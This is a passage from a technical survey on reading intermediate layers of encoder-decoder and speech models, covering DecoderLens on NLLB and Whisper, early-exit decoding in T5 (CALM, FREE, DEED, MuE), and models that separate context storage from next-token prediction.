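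The last two layers also shortened answers that were already correct. About 20% of their outputs were the previous layer's answer with some variables removed, 1.3 on average. In 2.6% of cases, layer 5 gave a correct answer and layer 6 a wrong one, though layer 6 had removed a necessary variable in only a fifth of these cases. Langedijk and colleagues compare these errors to overthinking, a deterioration in late layers that other researchers have reported in language models.

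This is the best evidence from DecoderLens that an encoder builds up its result in steps, because the errors at layer 3 follow a rule and accuracy can be compared with chance. Layer 3 could still contain the XOR information that two variables must differ, but in a form the decoder can't use until later encoder layers convert it.

### Translation into French and Zulu

NLLB is Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. Langedijk and colleagues applied DecoderLens to a version with 600 million parameters and 12 encoder layers, using 1,012 sentences. They translated between English and five other languages: French, Italian and Dutch, which have a lot of training text, and Xhosa and Zulu, which have little.

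From the lowest encoder layers, the decoder produced fluent sentences with little connection to the source. One English source sentence was about a man who appeared on a television shopping channel. The French output from layer 1 was about pausing a conversation on television. In the output from layer 4, the channel had been put up for sale, and in the output from layer 5, the man appeared on it. The output first included the detail that it was a shopping channel at layer 7. In a French sentence about a funeral in Rome, the decoder translated "enterrement" as "entertainment" from layers 4 and 5, which resembles the French word only in spelling, and as "funeral" from layer 6.

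Translation quality rose steeply about halfway up the encoder, except when the output language was Xhosa or Zulu. NLLB specifies the output language only to the decoder, so an English sentence has the same encoder states whether it is translated into French or Zulu. The difference must therefore come from the decoder, not from the encoder needing more layers to prepare a sentence for Xhosa or Zulu. Langedijk and colleagues also suspect that the decoder handles unfamiliar states poorly when translating into these languages.

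*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) studied the same encoder without its decoder, and its results support the importance of the middle layers. It compared the encoder's states for 101 basic concepts, such as body parts and natural phenomena, across 135 languages. The average similarity between words for the same concept rose from 0.35 after the first layer to 0.86 after the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 after the last. A related measure, which compares distances between different concepts with distances between words for the same concept, changed most sharply at the seventh layer.

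Mathewson placed words from all languages in the same English sentence, and attention mixes that sentence into each word's state, which probably accounts for part of the similarity. In a control with isolated words, distances between concepts were still 2.46 times those within them after Mathewson subtracted each language's average state. With shuffled labels, the ratio was 1.01. The encoder seems to develop a representation of meaning shared between languages, but this is different from predicting the next word in a translation.

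### Silence, stock phrases and loops in Whisper

OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech and translates it into English. Its encoder receives audio, so its input positions do not correspond to tokens. Langedijk and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper on 100 recordings in each of nine languages. In the medium version, which has 24 encoder layers, the first seven layers usually gave no output. For an English recording that began "turning off gadgets", layers 8 to 14 gave unrelated text such as "tornado" and "tony i am glad you are here". At layer 15 the sentence was almost complete, but it had "not news" where the speaker had said "not in use", an error that layer 21 corrected. Across languages, transcription became possible at lower layers than translation.

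In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied the same method, which they call Encoder Lens, to 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. They used Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers, and Qwen2-Audio. According to the paper, Qwen2-Audio combines an unmodified copy of that encoder with a language model of about seven billion parameters. The language model receives the encoder's output as a prefix to its text instead of through cross-attention.

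| Encoder layers | Output of Whisper's decoder | Output of Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Mostly empty or punctuation | Stock phrases |
| 20–26 | Empty, or fluent text that soon departs from the recording | Stock phrases and unrelated text |
| 27–30 | Often the same words over and over | Mostly accurate from layer 28 |
| 31–32 | Accurate | Accurate |

One recording began "Yes, I need repose". Whisper's decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." from layer 26. In Qwen2-Audio, "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at some layer for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever their language. Glazer and colleagues think the sentence comes from a collection of recordings used to train emotion recognition models.

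If the two encoders are identical, the columns describe the same hidden states. Given the states at layer 29, one decoder gets stuck in a loop and the other often transcribes the recording, so neither output can then be called the prediction of layer 29.

A layer can also encode information when its decoded output is empty. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder's states to distinguish pairs of word categories, such as countries and clothing. Some pairs were already fairly easy to separate at layers 18 to 21, where DecoderLens mostly returns nothing. At layer 25, where the output is still wrong, a probe identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) also bypass the decoder in *AudioSAE*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into a small number of active features, on every encoder layer of Whisper and found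 features for sounds such as laughter and whispering.

The encoder also affects which words the decoder gives a high probability. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings that each contained an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. When they replaced the activity of encoder components with activity from white noise, Whisper wrote the spoken word in 130 of those 153 cases. They tried many components, so chance may explain some of these corrections, but the result is causal evidence that the encoder represents which words are likely in context, as well as how the speech sounds.

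### Fluent text without evidence

Even with its full encoder, Whisper often produces sentences when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper-large-v3 on 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds. The model output words for 89.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. Zolkepli describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio, whose learned expectations about text determine the output when the audio provides little evidence.

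Probes can nevertheless detect the absence of speech from Whisper's internal states. Glazer and colleagues selected non-speech clips that Whisper had turned into coherent words, and a linear probe on decoder layers 10 to 28 distinguished these from real speech without error. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used the encoder's states to predict which non-speech clips would pass Whisper's own filter as speech, and deeper layers gave better predictions. In the large model, altering the relevant encoder features reduced the share of these clips that passed the filter from 86.9% to 27.3%. The encoder's states thus influence whether Whisper produces text, but a fluent sentence is weak evidence that those states contain the sentence's content.

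### What the decoder can make of a layer

A logit-lens readout depends on one hidden state, at a position where training set a next-token target. A DecoderLens output y₁, y₂, … has the probability

p(y₁ | E) · p(y₂ | y₁, E) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, E) · …

where E contains the normalized layer-i states at every input position. Each factor also depends on the decoder's weights and, after the first, on the text it has already generated. The output is what the decoder can make of layer i. The layer's own prediction would be a distribution computed from its states without the decoder's knowledge of language, and nothing in the architecture or training defines one.

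Suppose that, in the toy vocabulary of "Paris", "Rome" and "the", the decoder's earlier text and learned expectations contribute logits of 4, 1 and 2.5 respectively, and that the encoder's contribution through cross-attention adds to these. If the encoder contributes nothing, "Paris" has a probability of 0.79. If it adds 2 to the logit for "Rome", "Paris" falls only to 0.63 and still ranks first. DecoderLens returns "Paris" in both cases, although the encoder provided no evidence for it in the first and evidence against it in the second.

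In the terms used earlier, a correct output suggests that the information is *recoverable* from layer i, provided the decoder could not have guessed it. The decoder is far less likely to guess a name from a recording than the capital of a country named in the question. A correct output does not show that the model *uses* the information in this way, since the decoder normally never receives layer i directly. Incorrect or empty output is ambiguous, because the layer may lack the information or may hold it in a form the decoder cannot read. Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a trained map, like the one in the tuned lens, might reduce it.

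Replacing the encoder's states with noise or with states from an unrelated input helps separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's. Whatever still appears in the output after the replacement, like the correct format in the logic experiment, comes from the decoder.

### When an earlier encoder layer works better

In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether skipping the top encoder layers improves transcription in seven languages with little or no training data. They chose the best layer of Whisper-large-v2 on one set of recordings and measured its performance on another, which avoided the selection problem of the Flan-T5 experiment. The table gives character error rates, which can exceed 100% when the output contains many extra characters.

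| Language | All 32 layers | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 138.2% | 100.5% (layer 24) |
| Irish | 85.5% | 79.2% (layer 31) |
| Javanese | 41.3% | 36.1% (layer 29) |
| Kabuverdianu | 35.1% | 34.4% (layer 29) |
| Cebuano | 19.2% | 17.6% (layer 29) |
| Sorani Kurdish | 57.2% | 57.2% (layer 32) |
| Asturian | 16.4% | 16.4% (layer 32) |

When Whisper used all its layers, it often replaced Javanese words with Indonesian ones, while the output from layer 29 stayed closer to the sounds. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the top layers' stronger focus on meaning. They could match a spoken sentence to its translation by comparing encoder states from those layers, even after removing sentences with names and other words that sound alike in both languages. This matching worked less well with a similar model trained without translation.

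The Javanese result fits that explanation. The large gain for Kyrgyz may have another cause. An error rate of 138% suggests that the decoder was producing a lot of extra text, and the earlier layer may have led it to produce less.

### Encoders that have their own output

An encoder can be read directly if it was trained to make a prediction at each position. Wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from Meta, can use an output matrix instead of a decoder to convert the state for each short stretch of audio into a speech sound. In *When Less Is More?*, De Cristofaro, Vietti and colleagues (2026) applied this matrix to the upper layers of such a model, using 48 recordings in Sardinian. The error rate was 36.7% at the top layer, 35.4% two layers below and 66.1% five layers below. In 53 cases, a sound that was correct one or two layers below the top was wrong or missing at the top. These readouts are earlier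 versions of the model's final prediction, which is of the current sound rather than the next token.

Newer speech systems often pass audio to a decoder-only language model, which makes other readouts possible. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examined the adapters that connect the audio encoder to the language model in three such systems by finding the text token closest to each adapter output. In the two systems with a Whisper encoder, these tokens conveyed the meaning of the speech in English. In Phi-4-Multimodal, which has a different encoder, they were English words that approximated the sound of the speech. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that when a single stack learns to predict the next token in mixed speech and text, even the logit lens can recover the spoken words from intermediate layers.

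The evidence on text encoders is older than the evidence on speech encoders. The DecoderLens results on text come from Flan-T5 and NLLB, both released in 2022, and one small logic model. Developers still release encoder-decoder language models, such as T5Gemma 2 (2025), but no published study appears to have read that model's encoder layer by layer. The recent work on speech is mostly about Whisper, which was also first released in 2022.

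## T5 decoders that stop at an intermediate layer

Langedijk and colleagues point out that researchers can apply the logit lens to the decoder of an encoder-decoder model, because the decoder predicts next tokens.

Cross-attention adds one more term to the decoder's running sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + c(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where c(ℓ) is what layer ℓ brings in from the encoder. A decoder-only model also draws on its prompt at every layer, but its third layer can read only what two layers have made of the prompt. The third layer of a T5 decoder reads states that have passed through the whole encoder. This could improve early predictions, because even the first decoder layer has a fully processed input to work with. It could also make them less stable, if the cross-attention in each layer overturns the previous guess.

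Most of the evidence comes from research on early exit.

### CALM's exit rule

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) modified T5 so it can stop after any decoder layer, a method they call CALM. Their main model has eight encoder and eight decoder layers with a width of 512. They fine-tuned separate copies to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, translate English into French, and answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

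The encoder always runs in full. After each decoder layer, CALM computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold λ. At the first layer where the score reaches λ, the model outputs the top-ranked token in that layer's readout and skips the layers above. If no score reaches λ, the token comes from the top layer.

Schuster and colleagues tested three confidence scores:

- The softmax response is the gap between the two highest probabilities in the layer's readout.
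- Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer. It requires no readout until the model exits.
- The exit classifier is a small linear probe on the hidden state, trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final layer's.

In the toy model of the first section, the readout one layer below the top gave "Rome" a probability of 0.51 and "the" 0.31, so the softmax response, the difference between them, was 0.20. The model would stop at that layer and output "Rome" if the threshold were 0.1, but would run its last layer and output "Paris" if the threshold were 0.5. The cosine similarity between its last two states is 0.65.

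All decoder layers share one unembedding matrix. To make this matrix work for every layer, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a weighted sum of next-token losses, one per layer, with weights proportional to the layer's number. In an eight-layer decoder, the first layer's loss has a weight of 1/36 and the top layer's has 8/36, because 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. The full model performed about as well as it did with ordinary training.

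This training aligns early predictions by design, so CALM's results show how early a T5 decoder can learn to predict. An ordinary T5 decoder may not do so until a much later layer.

### Missing keys and values

When a token exits at layer 2, layers 3 to 8 never compute a hidden state for its position. A later token that needs layer 5 must attend to that position, but layer 5 has no keys or values for it. CALM copies the layer-2 state to the higher layers, a method introduced in earlier work on translation. Each higher layer then computes keys and values from the copy with its own matrices.

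To measure how much copying alone lowers quality, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle, a rule that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's. The oracle saves no time because it needs the full model's answer. On the summarization task, it used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers. Its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the same order, compared with 38.32 for the full model. The score was 38.31 even when every earlier position supplied only its first-layer state.

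Copying the finished keys and values instead of the hidden state lowered the score to 23.02. The residual stream helps explain the difference, because every layer learns to read from it, whereas the keys computed in layer 2 fit only that layer's queries.

In this small model, then, later tokens hardly depend on what the upper layers would have computed at earlier positions. The dependence may be weaker in summarization than in other tasks, because cross-attention gives every decoder layer access to the article.

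### Limiting the loss of quality

When Schuster and colleagues forced an error into a summary, an early error did more harm than a late one. They therefore let the threshold fall as the text grows:

λ(t) = 0.9λ + 0.1 e^(−τt/N)

where t is the token's position, N the maximum length and τ a constant that sets how quickly the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, it falls from 0.82 at the start to about 0.72 at the end.

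The remaining problem is choosing λ. A user specifies a tolerance δ for the loss of quality, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can be the difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, or the drop in quality relative to a human reference. CALM then tests thresholds on n calibration texts, from the strictest to the most permissive. If E is the average loss at a threshold, the test computes

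p = e^(−2n(δ − E)²)

when E is below δ, and p = 1 otherwise. It accepts the threshold if p is at most 0.05 and stops at the first failure. With 1,000 texts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average loss of 0.05 gives p = 0.007, which passes, and an average loss of 0.07 gives p = 0.17, which fails. (Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter formula in practice.)

Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can accept an unsuitable threshold only if the first unsuitable one it tests passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. The guarantee covers the average loss on new texts of the same kind, so the loss on a single text can still be much higher.

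The table gives the average number of decoder layers per token and the speedup of the whole model, encoder included, for the softmax response.

| Tolerated loss | Summarization | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 from the full model's text | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| 0.25 from the full model's text | 2.62 layers, 2.57× | 1.76 layers, 2.83× | 1.03 layers, 1.88× |
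| 0.02 relative to a reference | 3.75 layers, 1.96× | 3.19 layers, 2.10× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| 0.05 relative to a reference | 1.73 layers, 3.53× | 1.96 layers, 2.73× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |

Question answering uses the fewest layers but saves less time. Its answers average five tokens, compared with 82 for summaries, so the encoder takes up much of the total time.

The softmax response generally used the fewest layers, but it requires scoring all 32,128 vocabulary tokens after every layer. At the strictest setting for summarization, this more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic per token. The model still ran faster because the next layer can start while the scores are being computed. At that setting, the exit classifier used 7.16 layers and achieved the same speedup with almost no extra arithmetic, while hidden-state saturation skipped no layers.

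Schuster and colleagues also tried a 12-layer T5. The results were similar except in question answering, where reading every token from the first or second layer failed completely.

### FREE and larger models

In *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models*, Bae, Ko and colleagues (2023) repeated the oracle test on other T5 models and found that copying states does more harm in larger models and with longer outputs. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, copying lowered ROUGE-L by 0.22 points for T5-small and 1.00 for T5-large. For LongT5, a variant for long inputs, it lowered the score by 7.99 points on summaries of groups of news articles and 4.69 on summaries of patents. The LongT5 tests changed both the model and the data, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

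In the same tests, the state at the oracle's exit layer gave the same token as the state at the top layer, but the two states were less similar in larger models and longer texts. Their cosine similarity was 0.91 for T5-small on dialogue summaries and 0.69 for LongT5 on patents. Two states can give the same next token and still differ in other information that later positions would use.

Bae and colleagues trained all 24 decoder layers of T5-large to predict the next token, but the model still scored close to zero when every token exited at the first or second layer. It also wrote abnormally long texts, so it took more time than the full model. If they used CALM's weights, the first layer received only 1/300 of the total loss weight, which may explain part of this failure.

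Their own method, FREE, allows only two exits, one after a fixed number of lower layers (six worked well in T5-large) and one at the top. It also replaces copying with parallel decoding. The model stores the states of consecutive tokens that exit early. When a token needs the upper layers, all the stored states go through those layers with it, which produces their actual keys and values. On hardware built for parallel work, this takes about as long as processing one token. The model does not revise tokens it has already output.

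Bae and colleagues compared the two methods at the lowest threshold that kept 99% of the full model's quality. Each speedup is relative to the corresponding full model, so values below 1 mean early exit slowed generation.

| Task | CALM | FREE |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 0.72× | 1.50× |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.86× | 1.80× |
| Summaries of several articles (Multi-News) | 0.85× | 1.07× |
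| Patent summaries (BIGPATENT) | 0.65× | 1.62× |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 2.03× | 2.76× |
| German–English translation (IWSLT) | 1.00× | 1.07× |

The two methods differ in training, number of exits and treatment of missing states. To isolate the effect of the third difference, Bae and colleagues tested both treatments of missing states on the same two-exit model. On dialogue summaries with a threshold of 0.9, the model scored 46.35 with copying and 48.89 with parallel decoding.

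Copying also causes trouble in a decoder-only model. In *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained every layer of Llama-2-7B-chat to predict the next token, and then let tokens exit early with copied states. The model translated a short German sentence correctly, but on a longer one it repeated a fragment and never finished. Without the extra training, it finished the longer translation, though with stray characters. Shan and colleagues conclude that training every layer to predict had weakened the relation between the keys and values of neighboring layers.

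### DEED and its adapters

*DEED* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied early exit to LaTr++ and OFA, two encoder-decoder models that answer questions about images. It kept one shared output matrix but placed an adapter (a linear map followed by layer normalization) between each lower decoder layer and that matrix. The adapter does the same job as a tuned lens translator, but DEED trains it together with the model.

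The training loss adds the final layer's loss to the average of all the layers' losses, so in a 12-layer decoder the final layer counts 13 times as much as any other. Without the adapters, sharing one output matrix worked worse than giving each layer its own, which suggests that the layers' states remained in different formats even after training. With the adapters, the shared matrix worked better at nearly every layer.

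DEED computes an earlier token's missing keys and values at a given layer only when a later token enters that layer. For example, if an earlier token stopped at layer 1 and the current token enters layer 2, layer 2 processes both.

On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, DEED cut the 12-layer LaTr++'s decoder time from 104.3 to 46.1 milliseconds, while its score rose from 81.5 to 81.9. The 24-layer version's decoder time fell from 181.5 to 49.2 milliseconds, and its score rose from 83.5 to 83.8. On the other three question sets used to test the larger model, decoder time fell by 47% to 63%, and the change in score ranged from −0.4 to +1.2 points. OFA's decoder time fell less, by 36% on a general set of questions about pictures, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 79.0%.

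The older copying method lost about ten points on DocVQA with the same trained model, far more than CALM lost in summarization. Tang, Zhu and colleagues describe the older method in one place as copying keys and values, the variant that failed in CALM's tests, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm of copying hidden states.

Most tokens exited at the first layer, and the next largest group exited at the last. LaTr++ scored 77.5 on DocVQA with a single decoder layer, four points less than with twelve. The encoder evidently does much of the processing needed to answer these questions, and one decoder layer is often enough to turn its output into words. Later layers sometimes make answers worse, since the 12-layer model would score 85.0 if someone who knew the correct answers chose the exit layer for each question.

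### Why an exit classifier does not fit the encoder

All these methods run the full encoder. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You Need Multiple Exiting*, wanted to skip encoder layers too. They argue that a classifier of output confidence cannot decide when to stop the encoder, because there is no output until the encoder state has passed through the decoder. One could train a probe to predict whether skipping the remaining encoder layers would change the decoder's answer, but creating its training labels would require running the decoder.

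MuE stops the encoder and the decoder separately, each when the cosine similarity between its successive layers' states passes a threshold. In OFA, this similarity starts low in both stacks, rises over the first few layers and then stays level. MuE processes image and text separately in the encoder, so that each can stop at its own layer, and trains every decoder layer to predict.

In judging whether a picture supports a sentence, MuE skipped about half the layers, and accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.5%. In image captioning it skipped about 40%, and the CIDEr score, which compares a caption with human ones, fell from 146.7 to 137.0. Without the per-layer training, CIDEr dropped to 117.9 with only 25% of the layers skipped. The percentages of layers skipped do not measure running time.

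A hidden state can change little from one layer to the next before the encoder has finished processing the input. When MuE processed the text of the picture-and-sentence task with an average of 2.9 of the six encoder layers, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.5%. When it instead cut the image's layers to an average of 2.03, accuracy hardly changed. In captioning, the opposite was true: image layers mattered far more than text layers. Cosine similarity between layers can be high when a few large coordinates, like the two that dominate Pythia's states, stay constant while smaller coordinates that the decoder needs keep changing.

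### Flan-T5 without early-exit training

In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) read the decoder layers of Flan-T5 through the model's own output matrix, without training the lower layers. In their main example, the 24-layer model has to use the word "lacking" in its answer. The table gives the ranks of three candidate tokens at one position.

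| Decoder layer | "lacking" | "generally" | "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 405 | 1,315 |
| 8 | 5,585 | 494 | 414 |
| 14 | 3,350 | 285 | 120 |
| 18 | 164 | 111 | 88 |
| 22 | 180 | 106 | 66 |
| 24 | 5 | 12 | 8 |

Sun and colleagues attribute such swings to repeated cross-attention and say that decoder-only models refine their predictions more steadily. They did not run a decoder-only model, and their example only partly supports the claim, because the rank of "lacking" swings widely but that of "both" improves almost continuously. GPT-2's predictions do not always improve steadily either. For example, the copied word "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers. Sun and colleagues also argue that T5's intermediate decoder layers are never directly trained to predict the next token, but this is equally true of GPT-2's intermediate layers.

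One of their measurements is hard to interpret. The divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one rises from 0.0016 at layer 2 to 0.0266 at layer 22, even though the ranks improve over the upper layers. It should fall if the readout is approaching the output.

They also ran a more informative intervention, using prompts that ask for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb, which the model tends to complete in the familiar way. They averaged, over 100 examples, the hidden-state direction that makes the requested word more likely than the familiar one, then added this average direction at a single layer on new prompts. Adding it at layer 10 of 24 raised the share of correct endings from 52.0% to 99.7%. The best layers in the smaller models were 2 of 8 and 5 of 12. Adding the direction in the last layers had little effect, although the token ranks were still changing there.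 The middle of the decoder thus contains states that later layers use to determine the ending, at depths where the readout may not yet rank the word the model outputs highly.

### Llama 2 and a translation Transformer

Shan and colleagues used the same method to measure decoder-only and encoder-decoder models. For every generated token, they found the first layer at which the model's own output matrix ranks that token first. They ran the full model throughout, so no copied states affected the results, and they did not train any layer for early exit. They tested two Llama 2 chat models and one encoder-decoder, Transformer-Base, which was trained only to translate and is the smaller of the two standard sizes in the 2017 transformer paper. The table adds each average exit layer as a share of the decoder's depth.

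| Model | Task | Average best exit layer | Share of depth | Tokens that can exit early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Translation, ten directions | 23.49 of 32 | 73% | 88% |
| | Summarization | 21.11 of 32 | 66% | 95% |
| | Question answering | 20.67 of 32 | 65% | 97% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Translation, ten directions | 25.5 of 40 | 64% | 92% |
| | Summarization | 24.29 of 40 | 61% | 64% |
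| | Question answering | 23.47 of 40 | 59% | 72% |
| Transformer-Base | English–German (WMT14) | 4.92 of 6 | 82% | 57% |
| | German–English (IWSLT14) | 4.18 of 6 | 70% | 80% |

At first sight the encoder-decoder model settles later. But the models also differ in several other ways:

- The Llama models have 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Transformer-Base has well under 100 million.
- Llama 2 learned from general text and then from conversations, while Transformer-Base saw only pairs of translated sentences.
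- The tests used different texts, and Llama 2 translated in response to an instruction.
- The Llama models have 32 and 40 layers, compared with 6 in the Transformer-Base decoder.

Depth alone can account for much of the gap. A prediction that forms between two exits can only be read at the next one, which adds half a layer on average. That is 8% of a six-layer decoder but less than 2% of a 32-layer model. The last layer is also a larger share of the smaller decoder, a sixth rather than a thirty-second, so more of the smaller decoder's tokens will need its last layer. And because the method looks for the first match, a model with more layers has more chances to match the final token early by luck.

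In the study's appendix, which lists results by language pair, Llama 7B settled at an average of 22.44 of its 32 layers from German to English. That is 70% of its depth, the same as Transformer-Base. From English to German it averaged 24.47 layers, or 76%, compared with 82% for Transformer-Base. Subtracting half a layer from both English-to-German averages gives 75% for the 7B model and 74% for Transformer-Base. The 13B model settled earlier, at 57% and 67%, but it differs from the 7B model mainly in size. Shan and colleagues likewise attribute the smaller margin for early exit in Transformer-Base to its fewer layers rather than its encoder.

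These averages give the best layer in hindsight. A rule based on confidence has to select that layer while the model is running. Shan and colleagues found that such rules selected layers poorly in Transformer-Base without per-layer training, but came very close to the best layer after it. In Llama 2, the rules gave a slight speedup even without that training, and later research on early exit in open decoder-only models has extended this result.

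### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

No published study appears to compare intermediate-layer predictions from the decoder of an encoder-decoder model with those from a decoder-only model, using the same size, data and method for both. The closest is *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), which compares three six-layer stacks trained with the same architecture, starting weights and source sentences: the encoder of a translation model, a left-to-right language model, and a masked language model like BERT.

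They measured how much a hidden state reveals about a token, without using any output matrix. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they collected five million hidden states at each layer and grouped them into 10,000 clusters of similar states. They then computed the mutual information between cluster and token, which is how much knowing a state's cluster reduces uncertainty about the token.

In the language model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. In the translation encoder, information about the current token fell much less. The masked model first lost information about the current token and then recovered it in the top two layers, where it has to output that token. The results held for two language pairs, several amounts of data and different starting weights.

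The language model attends only to the preceding text, while the encoder attends to the whole sentence, so attention could explain part of the difference between them. But the masked model also attends to the whole sentence and still behaved differently from the encoder, which supports the view that the training target determines what the layers move toward. The encoder's states, which have no token to predict, keep most of their information about the current token. The experiment concerns only recoverable information, and Voita and colleagues did not examine the translation model's decoder.

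Comparing T5Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 would be a better test. According to *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), Google made T5Gemma 2 by converting Gemma 3, a pretrained decoder-only model, into an encoder-decoder, in sizes from 270 million to 4 billion parameters per stack. Applying the logit lens and a tuned lens to both models would keep depth, size and most of the training history the same. The conversion merged self-attention and cross-attention into one module, so a T5Gemma 2 decoder layer attends to the input and the decoder's earlier output together, much as Gemma 3 attends to a prompt and its continuation. The main remaining difference would be whether each layer gets its representation of the input from the layer below or from the top of the encoder.

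## Models that store context and predict in separate streams

An encoder-decoder model represents its input in one stack and predicts in another. A decoder-only model uses the same hidden states for both, and nostalgebraist's 2020 post noted the tension this creates. In 2026, researchers trained left-to-right language models that separate the two tasks. Comparing them with ordinary transformers helps explain why a middle layer contains a next-token prediction.

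### One hidden state, two jobs

Suppose a story begins "Nora Vance opened the door" and later mentions "Nora" again. At "Vance", the model has to predict "opened". At the second "Nora", it has to predict "Vance", which it can do easily by finding an earlier position that came right after "Nora". This works only if the hidden state at "Vance" stores the previous token, and that information is of little use for predicting "opened".

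Training adjusts the hidden state for both purposes. If ℓ(j) is the penalty at position j, the computation at position i receives the gradient

∇ℓ(i) + ∇ℓ(i+1) + ∇ℓ(i+2) + …

The first term improves the prediction at position i. The others improve later predictions, which depend on position i through its keys and values. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) propose that these two demands compete, and that a model predicts better if they act on different hidden states. The demands don't always conflict, since information that helps the current prediction often helps later ones too. But the paper cites earlier research on Pythia models, which found that they do some computation specifically for later predictions, and that larger models do more of it.

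### A second slot for every token

SPS inserts the same learned placeholder after every token. The token's slot stores context, and the placeholder's slot predicts the next token, so training applies the next-token loss only at placeholders. Both kinds of slot pass through the same layers with the same weights. Every slot can attend to all earlier tokens, but only to placeholders from the last 64 positions. The model discards older placeholders' keys and values, so its long-term memory is no larger than an ordinary transformer's.

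Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Doubling the number of slots requires 1.7 to 2 times as much arithmetic to process a text, so they also trained two controls with the same extra slots. In "2x Memory", the placeholders' keys and values are also permanent, so placeholders both predict and store. In "Delayed State", only the placeholders' keys and values are permanent, so the placeholders do all the storing as well as the predicting. The table gives the average penalty per token on held-out text, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

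| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | 2x Memory | Delayed State | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1,678 million | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

SPS had the lowest loss at every size, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points above the ordinary model's. Each result in the table comes from one training run, but SPS also did better than all three alternatives in a shorter test with three runs per model at 131 million parameters.

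The gap between SPS and the ordinary transformer grows with model size, from 0.042 to 0.068 nats, and Monea and colleagues expect it to keep growing. SPS's lead over Delayed State stays between 0.019 and 0.021 nats at every size, so the growth seems to come from the extra computation that SPS and Delayed State share. Separating the two streams contributes about 0.02 nats, which is half of the total gain in the smallest model and less than a third in the largest.

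Monea and colleagues measured the ratio of the gradient a slot receives from later losses to the gradient it receives from the immediate loss. Compared with an ordinary transformer, this ratio was higher in SPS's token slots and lower in its placeholders, as intended. After training, SPS also depended more on stored information than Delayed State did. Limiting the permanent memory to the last 64 positions raised SPS's loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as Delayed State's.

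### Two towers with their own weights

Because SPS uses the same weights for both jobs, it is hard to tell which computation serves which. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave each job its own stack of layers, or tower. The state tower is an ordinary left-to-right transformer without an output step. The prediction tower starts from a separate embedding of the current token, and each of its layers computes

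p(ℓ) = p(ℓ−1) + c(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

The prediction tower's running sum is that of a T5 decoder without the self-attention term, so prediction positions never attend to each other. The tower's cross-attention reads from the state tower, but nothing flows back into the state tower. Only the output of the prediction tower's top layer goes to the unembedding.

Kim compared two versions. In Two-tower, each prediction layer reads the state layer with the same number. In Sequential, every prediction layer reads the top state layer, as a T5 decoder reads the top of its encoder. Unlike a T5 encoder, the state tower processes the same text as the prediction tower and has access only to the tokens before the one being predicted.

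### What linear probes find in each stream

Kim trained linear probes to identify the next or the previous token from the hidden state at each layer. A lower loss means the probe can identify that token better from the state. The baseline is a bigram model, which uses only the current token and how often pairs of tokens occur, and has a loss of 5.24 nats in both directions. The table gives results for the top of each stream in 12-layer models and in pairs of 12-layer towers.

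| Stream | Next token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.69 | 3.98 |
| SPS, token slots | 5.35 | 2.70 |
| SPS, placeholder slots | 3.61 | 4.29 |
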